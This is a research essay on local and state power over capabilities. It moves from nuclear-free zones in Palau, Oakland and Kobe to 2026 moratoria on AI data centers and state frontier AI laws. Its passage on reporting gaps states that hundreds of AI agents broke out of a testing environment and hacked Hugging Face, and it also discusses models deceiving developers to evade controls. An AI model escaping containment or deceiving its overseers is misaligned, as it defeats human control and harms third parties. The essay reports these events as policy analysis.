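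GAO found that the cash shortage was real but that the government still had some choice in how it used its money. In July the government put $500,000 into a certificate of deposit. During the furlough it paid out more than $1.2 million in deferred wages, which could have kept some people at work. The furlough included about 190 employees whose salaries were fully covered by American grants. The president's office also controlled an account that paid over $10,000 to the chairman of the furloughed workers' committee.

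Some of the pressure was criminal. One legislator's colleagues said arsonists burned down his house, and in September gunmen fired at the home of the Speaker, who opposed the Compact. A group of 38 women had sued over the amendment. The night before their hearing, someone shot and killed the father of an activist who had helped them, and the women withdrew the case. The judge, suspecting intimidation, allowed them to reopen it, and they did the following spring.

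A Palauan trial judge ruled against the government again in April 1988, holding that the legislature had broken the constitution's rules for proposing an amendment. Those rules require a resolution backed by three-quarters of the members of each house. Only six of the sixteen members of the House of Delegates had voted for the bill, but the chamber's rules counted three abstentions as votes in favor. The appeals court upheld the ruling in August, so the 73 percent vote for the Compact was again too low.

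Threats and a furlough did not defeat the ban in 1987, because independent judges enforced it. But the judges could do nothing about the reason for the pressure, which was that American officials would not take the nuclear clause out of the Compact. In 1992, after President Bush had announced the removal of tactical nuclear weapons from American surface ships, Palau proposed removing the clause so that a simple majority could approve the rest. A United Nations review of the trusteeship's last years records the American answer that the clause was an integral part of the Compact. According to Shuster (1993), in *Micronesia in Review*, the State Department did not favor any changes to the Compact until Palau had amended its constitution. The Interior Department had also stationed an official in Palau in 1990 to oversee its affairs, which Palau's representative at the UN called a usurpation of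 the Palauan government's powers.

Palauans eventually changed the rule lawfully. Supporters of President Ngiratkel Etpison gathered about 3,300 signatures for an amendment that would let a simple majority approve the Compact. He tried to call the vote by executive order, but a judge stopped him because only the legislature could set the procedure. The legislature then set the vote for November 4, 1992, the day of the national elections, and the amendment passed with 61.8 percent. The courts upheld it, and on November 9, 1993, the Compact won 68 percent in its eighth referendum (the seventh had failed in 1990). It came into force on October 1, 1994.

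Palau's Compact passed in 1993 with a smaller share of the vote than the 72.19 percent that had failed in 1986, because the threshold had dropped. The constitution required 75 percent approval for an exception to the nuclear ban, but amending the constitution itself required only a majority of voters and majorities in three-quarters of the states, so a government willing to follow the amendment procedure always had an easier route.

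On paper, the United States had no right to store or test nuclear weapons in Palau, and it told the UN repeatedly in the early 1990s that it had no plans for bases there. But Palau gave up the power to refuse ships whose cargo the Americans would not disclose.

### Why a judge struck down Oakland's ordinance

Oakland did not need American aid in the way Palau did. Its problem was the Constitution of the United States.

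In November 1988, 57 percent of Oakland voters approved Measure T, the Nuclear Free Zone ordinance. It banned reactors and weapons facilities within the city limits (Los Angeles Times, 1990). It also gave companies two years to end nuclear weapons work in Oakland, required advance notice of radioactive shipments, and barred the city from buying from or investing in any "nuclear weapons maker" unless the city had no reasonable alternative (Los Angeles Times, *The State*, 1989).

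Many American cities had declared themselves nuclear-free by then, and the federal government had left them alone. Oakland differed because it tried to apply its law to federal activity. The Christian Science Monitor's *Oakland Ban Draws Controversy* reported that most city politicians had not supported the ordinance, but in May 1989 the city told the federal government it would try to enforce the ordinance. The Justice Department sued on September 6, saying the law could force some federal installations to leave. The Los Angeles Times' *Oakland Set for Showdown With Washington Over Nuclear-Free Zone* called the suit the first federal attack of its kind.

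In *United States v. City of Oakland*, according to a law review article by Nevins, the federal government argued that the city's ban violated the Constitution, which gives the power to wage war and provide for defense to the federal government and, through the Supremacy Clause, puts federal law above state and local law. It also argued that federal statutes preempted the ban, since Congress had already regulated nuclear energy in the Atomic Energy Act and the movement of dangerous materials in a separate law.

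Oakland's ban on weapons work conflicted with federal defense powers, because a city that closes a contractor's plant is in effect deciding what the armed forces can buy there. Its reactor ban conflicted with federal control of nuclear energy. The notice rule mattered more in Oakland than it would have in most towns, because shipments for federal agencies pass through the city's major port, freeways and rail lines.

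Judge John Vukasin ruled for the government on April 27, 1990, and issued his written opinion on August 23. He found the ordinance "invalid on its face", meaning its text was unlawful however the city applied it. The government therefore did not have to wait for Oakland to fine a contractor or stop a truck before challenging it.

A city's reasons can still affect how a court treats its ban. Nevins also cites a 1985 Massachusetts case about Cambridge, which had prohibited testing and storing several chemical warfare agents within the city. Arthur D. Little, a research company working for the Defense Department, challenged the rule, and the state's highest court upheld it as a protection of public health in a crowded city. Cambridge had restricted a specific hazard to its residents, while Oakland regulated the nuclear weapons industry itself and openly disagreed with national defense policy.

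### Kobe's certificate

The "Kobe Formula" dates to March 18, 1975, when the city's assembly resolved that no ship carrying nuclear weapons could enter the harbor and that visiting warships must officially declare that they had none on board (The Japan Times, 2014). The vote was unanimous (The Japan Times, *Kobe declaration a thorn in the side of diplomacy*, 2001).

Such a resolution would normally be declaratory, but this one had practical force because the city ran the port. Japan's Port and Harbor Act of 1950 made local governments the managers of most commercial ports, so warships needed the city to assign them a berth in Kobe. City staff could withhold a berth until they received the certificate.

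French, Indian and Italian ships supplied the declaration Kobe required. The US Navy refused to, as it later did with New Zealand. Japan Press Weekly (2025), a news service of Japan's progressive movements, counts 432 American warship visits to Kobe from 1960 to 1974, roughly 29 a year, and none in the fifty years after the resolution.

Kobe's rule was cruder than New Zealand's, which never depended on an American statement. Kobe asked for a document that the Americans would never sign, so it excluded every American warship, including the many that carried no nuclear weapons. This hurt the city after the earthquake of January 1995, when the United States offered naval help and Japanese authorities mostly declined it, partly because of the resolution.

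Japan's national government never overruled Kobe, though it had grounds to try. It is responsible for foreign policy, and Japan's agreement on American forces gives US military ships access to Japanese ports. But since 1967 Japanese governments had declared that the country would not possess, produce or admit nuclear weapons. Kobe was asking visiting ships to certify that they complied with that policy, so a minister who attacked the rule would have had to explain why the certificate was a problem.

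The United States also had little need of Kobe because it had its own naval bases in Japan, at Yokosuka and Sasebo, and The Japan Times found that it put little pressure on the city for decades. The matter had been dormant for 25 years when the American consul general, Robert Ludan, began to pursue it in 2000. Kobe's ban is therefore weaker evidence of what a city can withstand than its long survival suggests, because it was never seriously challenged as Palau's was.

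The record ended on March 24, 2025, when an American minesweeper docked at Kobe's Maya Wharf. Japan Press Weekly's *USS 'Warrior' arrives at Kobe wharf in disregard of 'Kobe Formula'* (2025) reported that about 120 people, including peace activists, gathered there. The U.S. Navy's *USS Warrior Visits Kobe* (2025) confirms the date and describes the port visit as scheduled. The claim that the ship came without a certificate comes from the news service, which clearly opposed the visit. But the claim fits fifty years of American practice, and signing a certificate would have been a sharp break with US policy.

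The Americans had applied to the city for permission, so Kobe's port office appears to have let the ship in. If it did so without the document, it must have relied on something else, perhaps the ship's type, since minesweepers are very unlikely to carry nuclear weapons. Kobe's approach would then be close to New Zealand's, which judges each ship on the evidence, and the rule would now depend on the discretion of whoever runs the port.

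Kobe's rule may also lose the protection of national policy. In November 2026, The Korea Daily's *Japan nuclear policy* (2026) reported that the government was considering whether to allow nuclear-armed American warships into Japan because of growing threats in East Asia. If it does, Kobe's rule will openly contradict national policy for the first time.

### Declarations, contracts and investments

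Most nuclear-free zones lasted without facing any of these tests because they restricted no one, which left courts nothing to strike down. The Los Angeles Times (1988) counted 143 in the United States in early 1988 and found that only a few went beyond symbolic acts such as putting up road signs. By April 1990 there were 169, in 26 states. Gillman, Graber and Whittington also call such declarations largely symbolic in their constitutional law casebook chapter, *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council*.

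A smaller group of places adopted ordinances with practical consequences. Takoma Park, Maryland, a city of 17,000 people near Washington, D.C., passed one in 1983 that became the model for most of the others. Berkeley, Marin County, Jersey City, Hoboken, Amherst and Hood River County in Oregon followed. The central and most usable provisions of these laws barred officials from spending or investing the city's money with companies that made nuclear weapons. Some of the laws also claimed to ban the weapons from the territory. The City of Berkeley's *Nuclear Free Berkeley Act*, for example, states in its findings that nuclear weapons are illegal and should be prohibited in the city.

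Oakland's Measure T contained both kinds of provision. After the court defeat, the city could no longer order weapons companies to leave, but it could still refuse to buy from them. The city council reaffirmed the measure in 1992 as far as the law allowed, according to Oakland Wiki's *Measure T*, a page on a volunteer-run local site. In 2013, the city found that the contractor it had chosen for a surveillance center was violating the measure.

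Courts generally give a government more freedom when it is buying than when it is regulating, because any customer may choose its suppliers. But critics argued that the nuclear ordinances broke state laws requiring cities to accept the lowest responsible bidder, and that boycotting weapons makers was really an attempt to regulate them. The Supreme Court limited this freedom in *Crosby* (2000), the case that Gillman and colleagues introduce. It struck down Massachusetts's restrictions on buying from companies that did business with Burma, because Congress had since set its own sanctions policy and the state's law interfered with it.

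The purchasing bans therefore survived partly because the federal government tolerated them. It sued over the ordinance that threatened its installations and shipments, but had little reason to contest which companies supplied Takoma Park with office equipment. The cities that adopted such rules bought far too little to change what weapons makers produced, although Robert Alpern, who chaired Takoma Park's nuclear-free committee, predicted in 1988 that the movement would become "a very profound force in our society".

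### What makes a local ban hold

Control over physical access made the most difference to enforcement. Kobe assigned berths and New Zealand decided which ships could enter its harbors, so each could keep a ship out by withholding permission. To enforce its ban on weapons work, Oakland had to act against companies and federal agencies already in the city, and it had no practical way to make the armed forces comply. Palau could only refuse to sign an agreement with the United States, which gave it leverage as long as the United States wanted operating rights it did not already have under international law.

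Local control over access is of little use if a higher government can take it away. Oakland lost because the federal government could override its ban and wanted to. The ban's 57 percent majority made no difference once a judge ruled that the power to regulate defense was federal. The law was less clear in Kobe's case, and politics decided the outcome. A city can keep a rule for a long time if the national government has publicly endorsed the same goal, but a change in national policy can end that protection.

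Palau's experience shows that a government also needs income that does not come from the capability holder. Palau's courts enforced the ban against its president in 1983, 1986 and 1988, and no American judge could overrule them. But enforcing the ban caused hardship for teachers, hospital patients and civil servants, who could end it by voting yes. Financial pressure took much longer than the lawsuit against Oakland, but it changed the voters' decision, which no court could reverse.

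These are only a few cases, and Palau was weak in so many ways that nobody can say how it would have voted with a balanced budget. Still, they suggest that a council's refusal of a data center will last only if the state or federal government cannot or will not take away the council's power to refuse, and if the town can do without the taxes the developer offers.

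## Can a town, county or state keep AI data centers out?

An American town or state can usually keep out a large data center that it has not yet approved, at least for a year, but it has much more trouble stopping one that already holds permits. In 2026, hundreds of local governments paused or banned data center construction, and developers sued several of them within weeks. The pauses have so far barely changed how much computing capacity the country is building.

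### What a local government can refuse

Zoning is the broadest of these powers. A zoning code divides a town into districts and lists what owners may build in each, so a council can confine data centers to industrial land, require a hearing for each one, or ban them by leaving them off every list. But Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026), a lawyers' guide to the disputes, predicts that courts will strike down almost any permanent ban, because a town generally can't exclude a lawful use of land altogether.

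At least three local governments have enacted permanent bans on data centers: Marshall County, Indiana; Monterey Park, California; and St. Charles, Missouri. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reports the list from a National League of Cities tracker. Monterey Park's voters passed their ban by ballot measure, which supporters liked because future city councils cannot overturn it. Governing reported that the developer there had already withdrawn in March, so nobody had an obvious reason to sue.

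Most governments choose a moratorium instead. Courts tend to accept a length of about 12 months, according to Legal 500. New Hampshire, Oregon and Minnesota have statutes on local moratoria, while in some other states a council has to rely on its general police power, which some courts read more broadly than others. Small drafting mistakes can also defeat a moratorium. Many courts will not let a council suspend a zoning ordinance by resolution, and a loose definition of "data center" may cover the server room of an ordinary business.

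Refusing electricity would be the most effective way to keep data centers out. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) calls power and grid capacity the dominant constraint on where developers build, since AI sites often need hundreds of megawatts. But towns rarely control the grid. In June 2026 a developer sued the city of Eagan, Minnesota, over a moratorium on large electrical service, arguing that only the state's Public Utility Commission may regulate electricity demand. Utilities and grid operators have more freedom to refuse service. AEP Ohio refused new data center connections until July 2025, according to the AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, and the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, has paused approvals for large new ones since August 2026.

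States can also withhold environmental permits, such as those for water that runs off a building site. This lets a governor stop a project without changing local zoning. New York and Texas both did this in 2026.

### The 25-megawatt cap

Voters in the Midwest mostly limited data centers by electrical demand instead of floor area, usually to 25 megawatts. Ballotpedia's *Voters in at least five jurisdictions will decide ballot measures* describes a proposed Ohio initiative that would have banned larger data centers statewide. The initiative did not qualify for the 2026 ballot, but towns such as Trenton adopted the same limit.

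The cap is meant to exclude "hyperscale" campuses, the very large sites that cloud and AI companies build. According to the National Law Review (2026), 20 to 25 megawatts roughly matches what the public thinks of as a normal data center. Critics say that nobody has given a clear technical basis for the number, that demand is hard to measure, and that the cap reflects outdated figures for average facility size. The cap may even be below the level at which utilities start to treat a customer as a large load.

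A 25-megawatt cap doesn't keep AI data centers out, though. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts while their much larger sites faced delays. A site that size could train a model that meets California's definition of a frontier model. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 25 megawatts would power about 18,000 chips. At a thousand trillion operations a second each, they would reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in a little over nine weeks. Real training runs get less out of each chip and would take longer.

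### The votes of 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored limits in 40 of them. According to Ballotpedia figures reported in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026), voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects. Some of the 27 approved measures fall short of a ban because they apply only above a size threshold or for a period such as 180 days, and any that only express opposition are not binding.

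Seattle's council received more than 98,000 emails before voting for its pause in June, according to Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1*. States found it harder to agree on a rule.

| Measure | Size covered | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle Ordinance 127447 | Above 20 megavolt-amperes | 365 days | Passed 9–0 on June 9 |
| New York legislature's bill | 20 megawatts or more | One year from signing | Passed both houses on June 4; the governor issued her own order instead |
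| New York Executive Order 62 | 50 megawatts or more | Until the state finishes an environmental study | Took effect on July 14 |
| Maine LD 307 | Over 20 megawatts | Until November 2027 | Vetoed |

New York's bill would have barred the state's environmental agency from issuing any new approval to a large data center unless construction had already begun. It passed the Senate 44–16 and the Assembly 102–39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul's office said the bill was complex and needed more work. Hochul's own order pauses only the agency's review of applications that were still incomplete on July 14. The order does not affect local permits, and it exempts data centers that mainly serve manufacturing, research, education or medical care, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts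 First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026).

The order contains no deadline, so the pause lasts as long as the study does (Foley & Lardner, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026). Hochul estimated that the pause would last about a year, and news reports usually describe the order as a one-year ban.

The difference between a 20- and a 50-megawatt threshold probably matters less than it seems. At the end of 2025, developers had asked to connect 48 large projects to New York's grid, totalling about 12,000 megawatts, or 250 megawatts each on average. Most of that capacity is presumably in projects above both thresholds. New York also had little to lose, since the biggest data centers had not been going there (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*).

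Maine Governor Janet Mills vetoed the state's moratorium because it would have blocked a data center project in a town that had struggled since its mill closed. Some evidence supports the hope of new jobs. *Data Center Agglomeration* cites research finding that counties gain 3.5 to 5 percent in private employment over five to six years after their first large facility opens.

Texas's environmental regulator stopped issuing data center permits in September, after Governor Greg Abbott told it to. Abbott had the pause lifted on November 17, after losing his race for re-election. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new pause from January 19, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026).

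### Why the counts of local bans differ

Published counts of local bans in 2026 range from 69 to more than 500. They differ partly because they were made on different dates, while local governments were adopting bans quickly. Iceotope's tracker lists at least 42 between June 2 and July 29. The rest of the difference comes from what each tracker includes and how thoroughly its compilers search.

| Date in 2026 | Counted by | Number | What the number covers |
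|---|---|---|---|
| April | Interconnected Capital | 69 | Jurisdictions with data center bans or pauses |
| April | *Moratorium Nation* | 148 | Pauses in force on data centers, solar, wind, battery storage or crypto mining |
| Summer | Interconnected Capital | 127 | Active data center restrictions |
| August | National League of Cities | 76 | Local governments that had at least attempted a pause or ban |
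| Summer | The Information | Over 500 | Towns and counties with bans or restrictions |
| September | SemiAnalysis | Over 300 | Local moratoria, including a few permanent zoning bans |

The figure of 69 comes from a tracker run by Interconnected Capital, an investment firm, and Deseret News (2026) dates it to April. Even that number is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US* put 69 in its headline, but its text gives 50 active bans and four permanent ones, or 78 entries including proposed and expired measures. Engineering Inc.'s *Pausing Progress?* reported that the same tracker later reached 127.

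*Moratorium Nation* (2026), an open dataset by Michael Bommarito, looks larger for April because it also covers other industries. The National League of Cities' count of 76 is certainly too low, since Georgia Tech researchers found almost 40 local moratoria in Georgia alone. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) reports a count by SemiAnalysis, a chip and data center research firm. SemiAnalysis found 45 in Michigan, where many of the governments involved are small townships that a casual search would miss. The Information's count of 500, reported by Techstrong.it, includes "restrictions", which can mean zoning changes that still allow data centers.

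### Trenton and the permits it had already issued

Trenton, Ohio, changed its zoning in 2025 to allow data centers in an industrial district. Prologis, a real estate company, then planned a data center there that would cover nearly a million square feet and need 250 megawatts of power. The city began approving plans in September 2025 and issued a zoning certificate on December 16. A resident appealed in April 2026 and lost in June, and the city kept issuing permits in the meantime.

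On November 3, about 80 percent of Trenton's voters approved Issue 17, which amended the city charter to ban data centers above 25 megawatts. Six days later, lawyers for local taxpayers demanded that the city revoke the certificate. Prologis sued the city in federal court on November 12, saying it had already spent more than $42 million.

The company's case rests on vested rights. In most American states, once a government has approved a project and the owner has spent substantial money relying on that approval, a later change in the rules cannot take the permission away. Prologis calls its data center a "vested, permitted, and substantially constructed project" in its complaint, quoted in WVXU's *Developer sues Trenton over voter-approved data center ban*. It wants the court to declare the ban unconstitutional and to stop it from blocking the project. A judge could protect the project without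 striking down the ban, which would leave Trenton with a valid ban that does not apply to the data center that prompted the fight.

The city has said it will defend the suit. The $42 million is a small part of what a 250-megawatt data center costs, but Prologis only has to show that it relied substantially on the city's approval. States disagree about when rights vest. Some courts require physical construction, even if the developer owns the land and has a permit. This is a problem for data center developers, who spend heavily on land, engineering and utility agreements before they break ground.

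In Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, developers submitted a plan before the city adopted new zoning rules in October 2026. The planning commission approved it 5–0 in November because it had to judge the application under the old rules. By contrast, a Pennsylvania township adopted a pause before the developer NorthPoint had applied for the special permission it needed, which delayed local approval until the following year. Residents therefore have the most power before a developer applies, when most of them haven't yet heard of the project.

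### Hill County's repeal

A government also needs legal authority to impose a pause. In early May 2026 the commissioners of Hill County, Texas, voted 3–2 for a one-year moratorium on new data centers outside the county's towns. On May 27 a company with rights to buy 800 acres there filed *RCM Hill LLC v. Hill County*, case 6:26-cv-00340, in the federal court for the Western District of Texas.

K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Texas County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) summarizes the complaint's two main arguments. The first was that a Texas county has no general police power and may do only what state law authorizes, and that no state law authorizes a moratorium on development. The second was that the pause took the company's property without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires, because it made the company's purchase rights worthless.

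The county repealed the moratorium and set up a review that requires developers to submit details of a project's infrastructure, traffic and resource use. K&L Gates, a law firm that advises investors, thinks the quick repeal supports the claim that counties lack this power. But the rural county may just as well have repealed the moratorium because it did not want to pay for a federal lawsuit or risk owing damages. No judge ruled on either argument, and the county's authority to run the new review is also uncertain.

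The state of Texas had the power that Hill County lacked, and used it a few months later. So the same pause can be lawful or unlawful depending on which level of government adopts it. Oakland ran into the same problem when it tried to regulate the nuclear weapons industry. A state can also share its power with local governments, as South Dakota did in 2026 when it passed a law letting them ban or regulate data centers, according to CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*.

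### Federal land beside Boulder City

In Boulder City, Nevada, a developer wanted to build a data center on city-owned land and also asked the federal Bureau of Land Management (BLM) to let it build one on nearby federal land in place of a planned solar project. In May 2026 the city's planning commission recommended rejecting the city site. In June BLM approved the federal one without a new environmental review, treating the data center as much the same project as the solar farm. The city attorney told reporters that nobody had consulted the city.

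In November, nearly 71 percent of voters opposed allowing data centers on a large area of city-owned land. The vote had no effect on the federal site. An appeals board in the Interior Department, BLM's parent agency, halted that site's approval in September. In October the decision was set aside for further review by BLM, so the project could still go ahead. This account comes from KVNF's *Trump Administration Pushes Data Centers on Public Land*, an opinion column by an opponent of such projects.

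Developers can use federal land to get around a local ban only where there is a lot of it, mostly in the western states. But this use is growing. One company wants about 9,000 acres of Bureau of Land Management land in Utah for a nuclear-powered data center complex, and the Energy Department has chosen four of its sites for possible private data centers. Bills by Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Rashida Tlaib would ban data centers on federal land.

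A developer can sometimes avoid a city's rules if the city removes the land from its limits. Brownsville, Texas, did this with land where SpaceX plans a data center, so the city's moratorium does not apply there.

### 75 projects or three

Two estimates of the effect of local opposition seem to contradict each other. *Q1 2026* (2026), by Data Center Watch, a research project that follows opposition groups, found that opponents had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion between January and March. SemiAnalysis concluded in the autumn that more than 300 local moratoria, together with New York's pause, would probably delay three projects totalling 2.3 gigawatts. It expected 38 gigawatts of American capacity in 2027.

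The two studies measured different things. Data Center Watch counts projects that ran into local opposition of any kind, including petitions, protests and lawsuits. If a developer gives up because of angry hearings, the project counts even if there is no ban. SemiAnalysis asked only whether a moratorium would delay a project's delivery. Its analysts, helped by AI agents, checked each restriction against records of thousands of projects. A project counted as delayed only if the rule applied to its land, was in force at the right time, and covered the planned use in a way the developer couldn't work around.

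Few projects met that test. About 21 gigawatts of planned capacity was in places with moratoria, but many developers already had their approvals, or faced lawsuits or equipment shortages that would delay them longer than the pause. Michigan's 45 moratoria had almost no effect on the forecast. Of the 2.3 gigawatts, 0.8 came from New York State's order, so local bans accounted for only about 1.5. The 2.3 total leaves out the Texas permit pause.

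"Blocked or delayed" is also a loose category. An earlier Data Center Watch summary covering two years counted $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed, so most of the money was in projects that might still go ahead. Counts of cancellations alone are much lower. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that Heatmap Pro, a data service, found 25 cancellations due to local opposition in 2025, totalling 4.7 gigawatts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites The Economist for at least 20 in the first quarter of 2026.

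Many announced projects were also never likely to be built, because developers apply in several places at once and then choose the best one. Goldman (2026), in *Americans are rallying against data centers. Surprisingly few are actually getting built*, reported that companies have plans for 565 gigawatts. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a real estate professor at Columbia Business School, expects 180 of those to be built over the next decade. A town that defeats one of three duplicate applications adds to Data Center Watch's total without reducing the capacity that gets built.

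Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the cost of the 180 gigawatts at about $10 trillion, or $55 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, $130 billion buys roughly 2.3 gigawatts. This matches SemiAnalysis's figure only by coincidence, since the two cover different projects. If the announced values leave out the chips, they would imply much more capacity. Still, $130 billion is a smaller share of the industry than it sounds.

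SemiAnalysis is the better guide to the effect on total capacity, though mainly for 2027, when most of what will open is already under construction. Rystad Energy, a research company, forecasts 121 gigawatts of additions from 2027 to 2030 and thinks the pauses will delay about 1 gigawatt, or about 3 if Texas starts a new pause. If the pauses lasted another year, they would delay over 10 gigawatts. Slow construction causes much more delay, pushing nearly a third of the capacity expected for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year.

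Rystad Energy also expects new terms for grid connections to outlast the moratoria. For contracts signed from January, Virginia will require data centers to commit to 14 years of service and post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. That is up to $375 million for a 250-megawatt project, which should discourage speculative applications.

### How much capacity moves elsewhere

Leakage is the share of a restricted activity that moves to another place instead of stopping. Suppose a town blocks a 250-megawatt data center and leakage is 90 percent. The developer, or a competitor serving the same customers, builds 225 megawatts somewhere else, so total capacity is 25 megawatts lower than if the town had allowed the project. At 50 percent leakage, it would be 125 megawatts lower.

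Moving also delays the project. If the 225 megawatts open 18 months later than they would have in the first town, AI companies lose the use of that capacity in the meantime, on top of the 25 megawatts that nobody builds. A government that wants to slow AI down might value that delay more than the permanent loss.

Nobody has measured leakage from local data center bans directly, but the indirect evidence suggests that it is high. Rystad Energy expects most delayed capacity to be running by the end of 2030. After a trip to Michigan and Ohio, Archie Hall of The Economist guessed that politics would affect where companies build data centers more than whether they build them. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) modelled projects around the world that were delayed by waits for grid connections, not by bans, and found that building elsewhere could bring more than 95 percent of that capacity online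 by 2030. That estimate covers what is physically and economically possible rather than what companies would do, and it assumes they could move to another continent.

Leakage might be lower mainly because power is limited. A blocked developer needs another site with hundreds of megawatts available, and other developers are competing for those sites. As more places refuse, the remaining sites fill up and each new refusal reduces total capacity by more. A pause covering a whole country would leave companies only foreign sites, which is one reason some campaigners want a national moratorium.

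### Are these restrictions on AI?

Leakage does not matter to a resident who objects to noise, because she gets what she wanted if the data center goes to the next county. Most opponents seem to be in her position. Data Center Watch's earlier summary lists higher utility bills, water use, noise, property values and the loss of green space as the common complaints. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, classified 12.8 percent of the posts against data centers as "political opposition", which included support for Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a national pause. Even those posts were largely about the speed of construction.

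These measures are binding restrictions on buildings that AI companies need, but few of the people voting for them were trying to limit what AI can do. Most of the rules apply to any large data center, though Vermont's legislature considered a bill aimed specifically at "AI data centers" above 100 megawatts, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*.

The motive for a restriction affects how long it lasts, because a developer can often fix the problem that residents complain about. It can pay for its own grid connection, recycle its cooling water or give the town money. St. Louis negotiated about $15 million in community benefits in return for a proposed data center. Most of the Democrats who won governorships in November had campaigned on making data centers pay their grid costs, not on stopping them. Such deals would not address fears about advanced AI itself, since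 the data center would still open and run the same models.

Cambridge's success in court and Oakland's defeat suggest that local complaints make a ban easier to defend. A council that cited the danger of superintelligence in its zoning findings would give a developer's lawyers a new argument, while findings about water pressure and electricity bills would be legally familiar.

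## Can a US state impose binding duties on the companies that build advanced AI?

A state can regulate an AI company itself, whereas a town that refuses a data center restricts only a building, and the company can run the same model somewhere else. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier developers since September 2025. These laws require large developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and, in Illinois, pay for an outside audit. They are binding because a large developer that breaks them risks a civil penalty, but none of them stops a company from building a model, however powerful.

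### What the three laws require

California's Senate Bill 53 came first, and the other two largely follow its design. The bill's threshold of 10^26 operations includes computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer therefore can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

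The act requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety plan, called a "frontier AI framework", that explains how the company tests models for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The act forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and forbids retaliation against safety staff who report a danger to the authorities.

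New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and signed amendments to it in March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so a company doesn't need an office in the state to be covered. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* reports that the act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to evaluate large developers.

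Illinois followed in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315, which has the strictest requirement of the three state laws. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, which neither of the other two states requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
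|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety plans and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Revenue above which the heaviest duties apply | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
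| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The Illinois law's dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and its reporting deadlines come from the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

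These duties are weaker than they look, because each company writes much of the standard it has to meet. California's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer decides what to promise. It can also weaken the framework later, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A company with a detailed framework therefore takes on more legal risk than one with a vague framework. The $1 million penalty is also small, less than a day's revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, though penalties for several violations would add up.

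The reporting rule has a gap too. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, as Athrappully (2026) describes in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*. California's act defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and nobody died in the July attack. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Whether the attack qualifies is arguable, and a company's lawyers would probably say it does not.

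### The stricter bills that didn't survive

Legislators in California and New York started with more demanding proposals. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which was more punitive than the bill that replaced it, SB 53. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

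New York's original bill would have prohibited the release of "high-risk models", according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025). Leading the Future, a political fund that had raised over $100 million from AI investors and executives, launched a multimillion-dollar campaign against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores. The final text, rewritten to resemble California's law, has no such prohibition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments also cut the penalties to a tenth.

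Not all companies opposed what was left. Anthropic backed SB 53, saying that it would formalize processes the leading developers already followed. The legislature also found, in the act, that major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily. So these laws are good evidence that a state can make a voluntary practice compulsory, but much weaker evidence that it could impose a duty the companies seriously wanted to avoid.

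### Why California can do this more easily than Vermont

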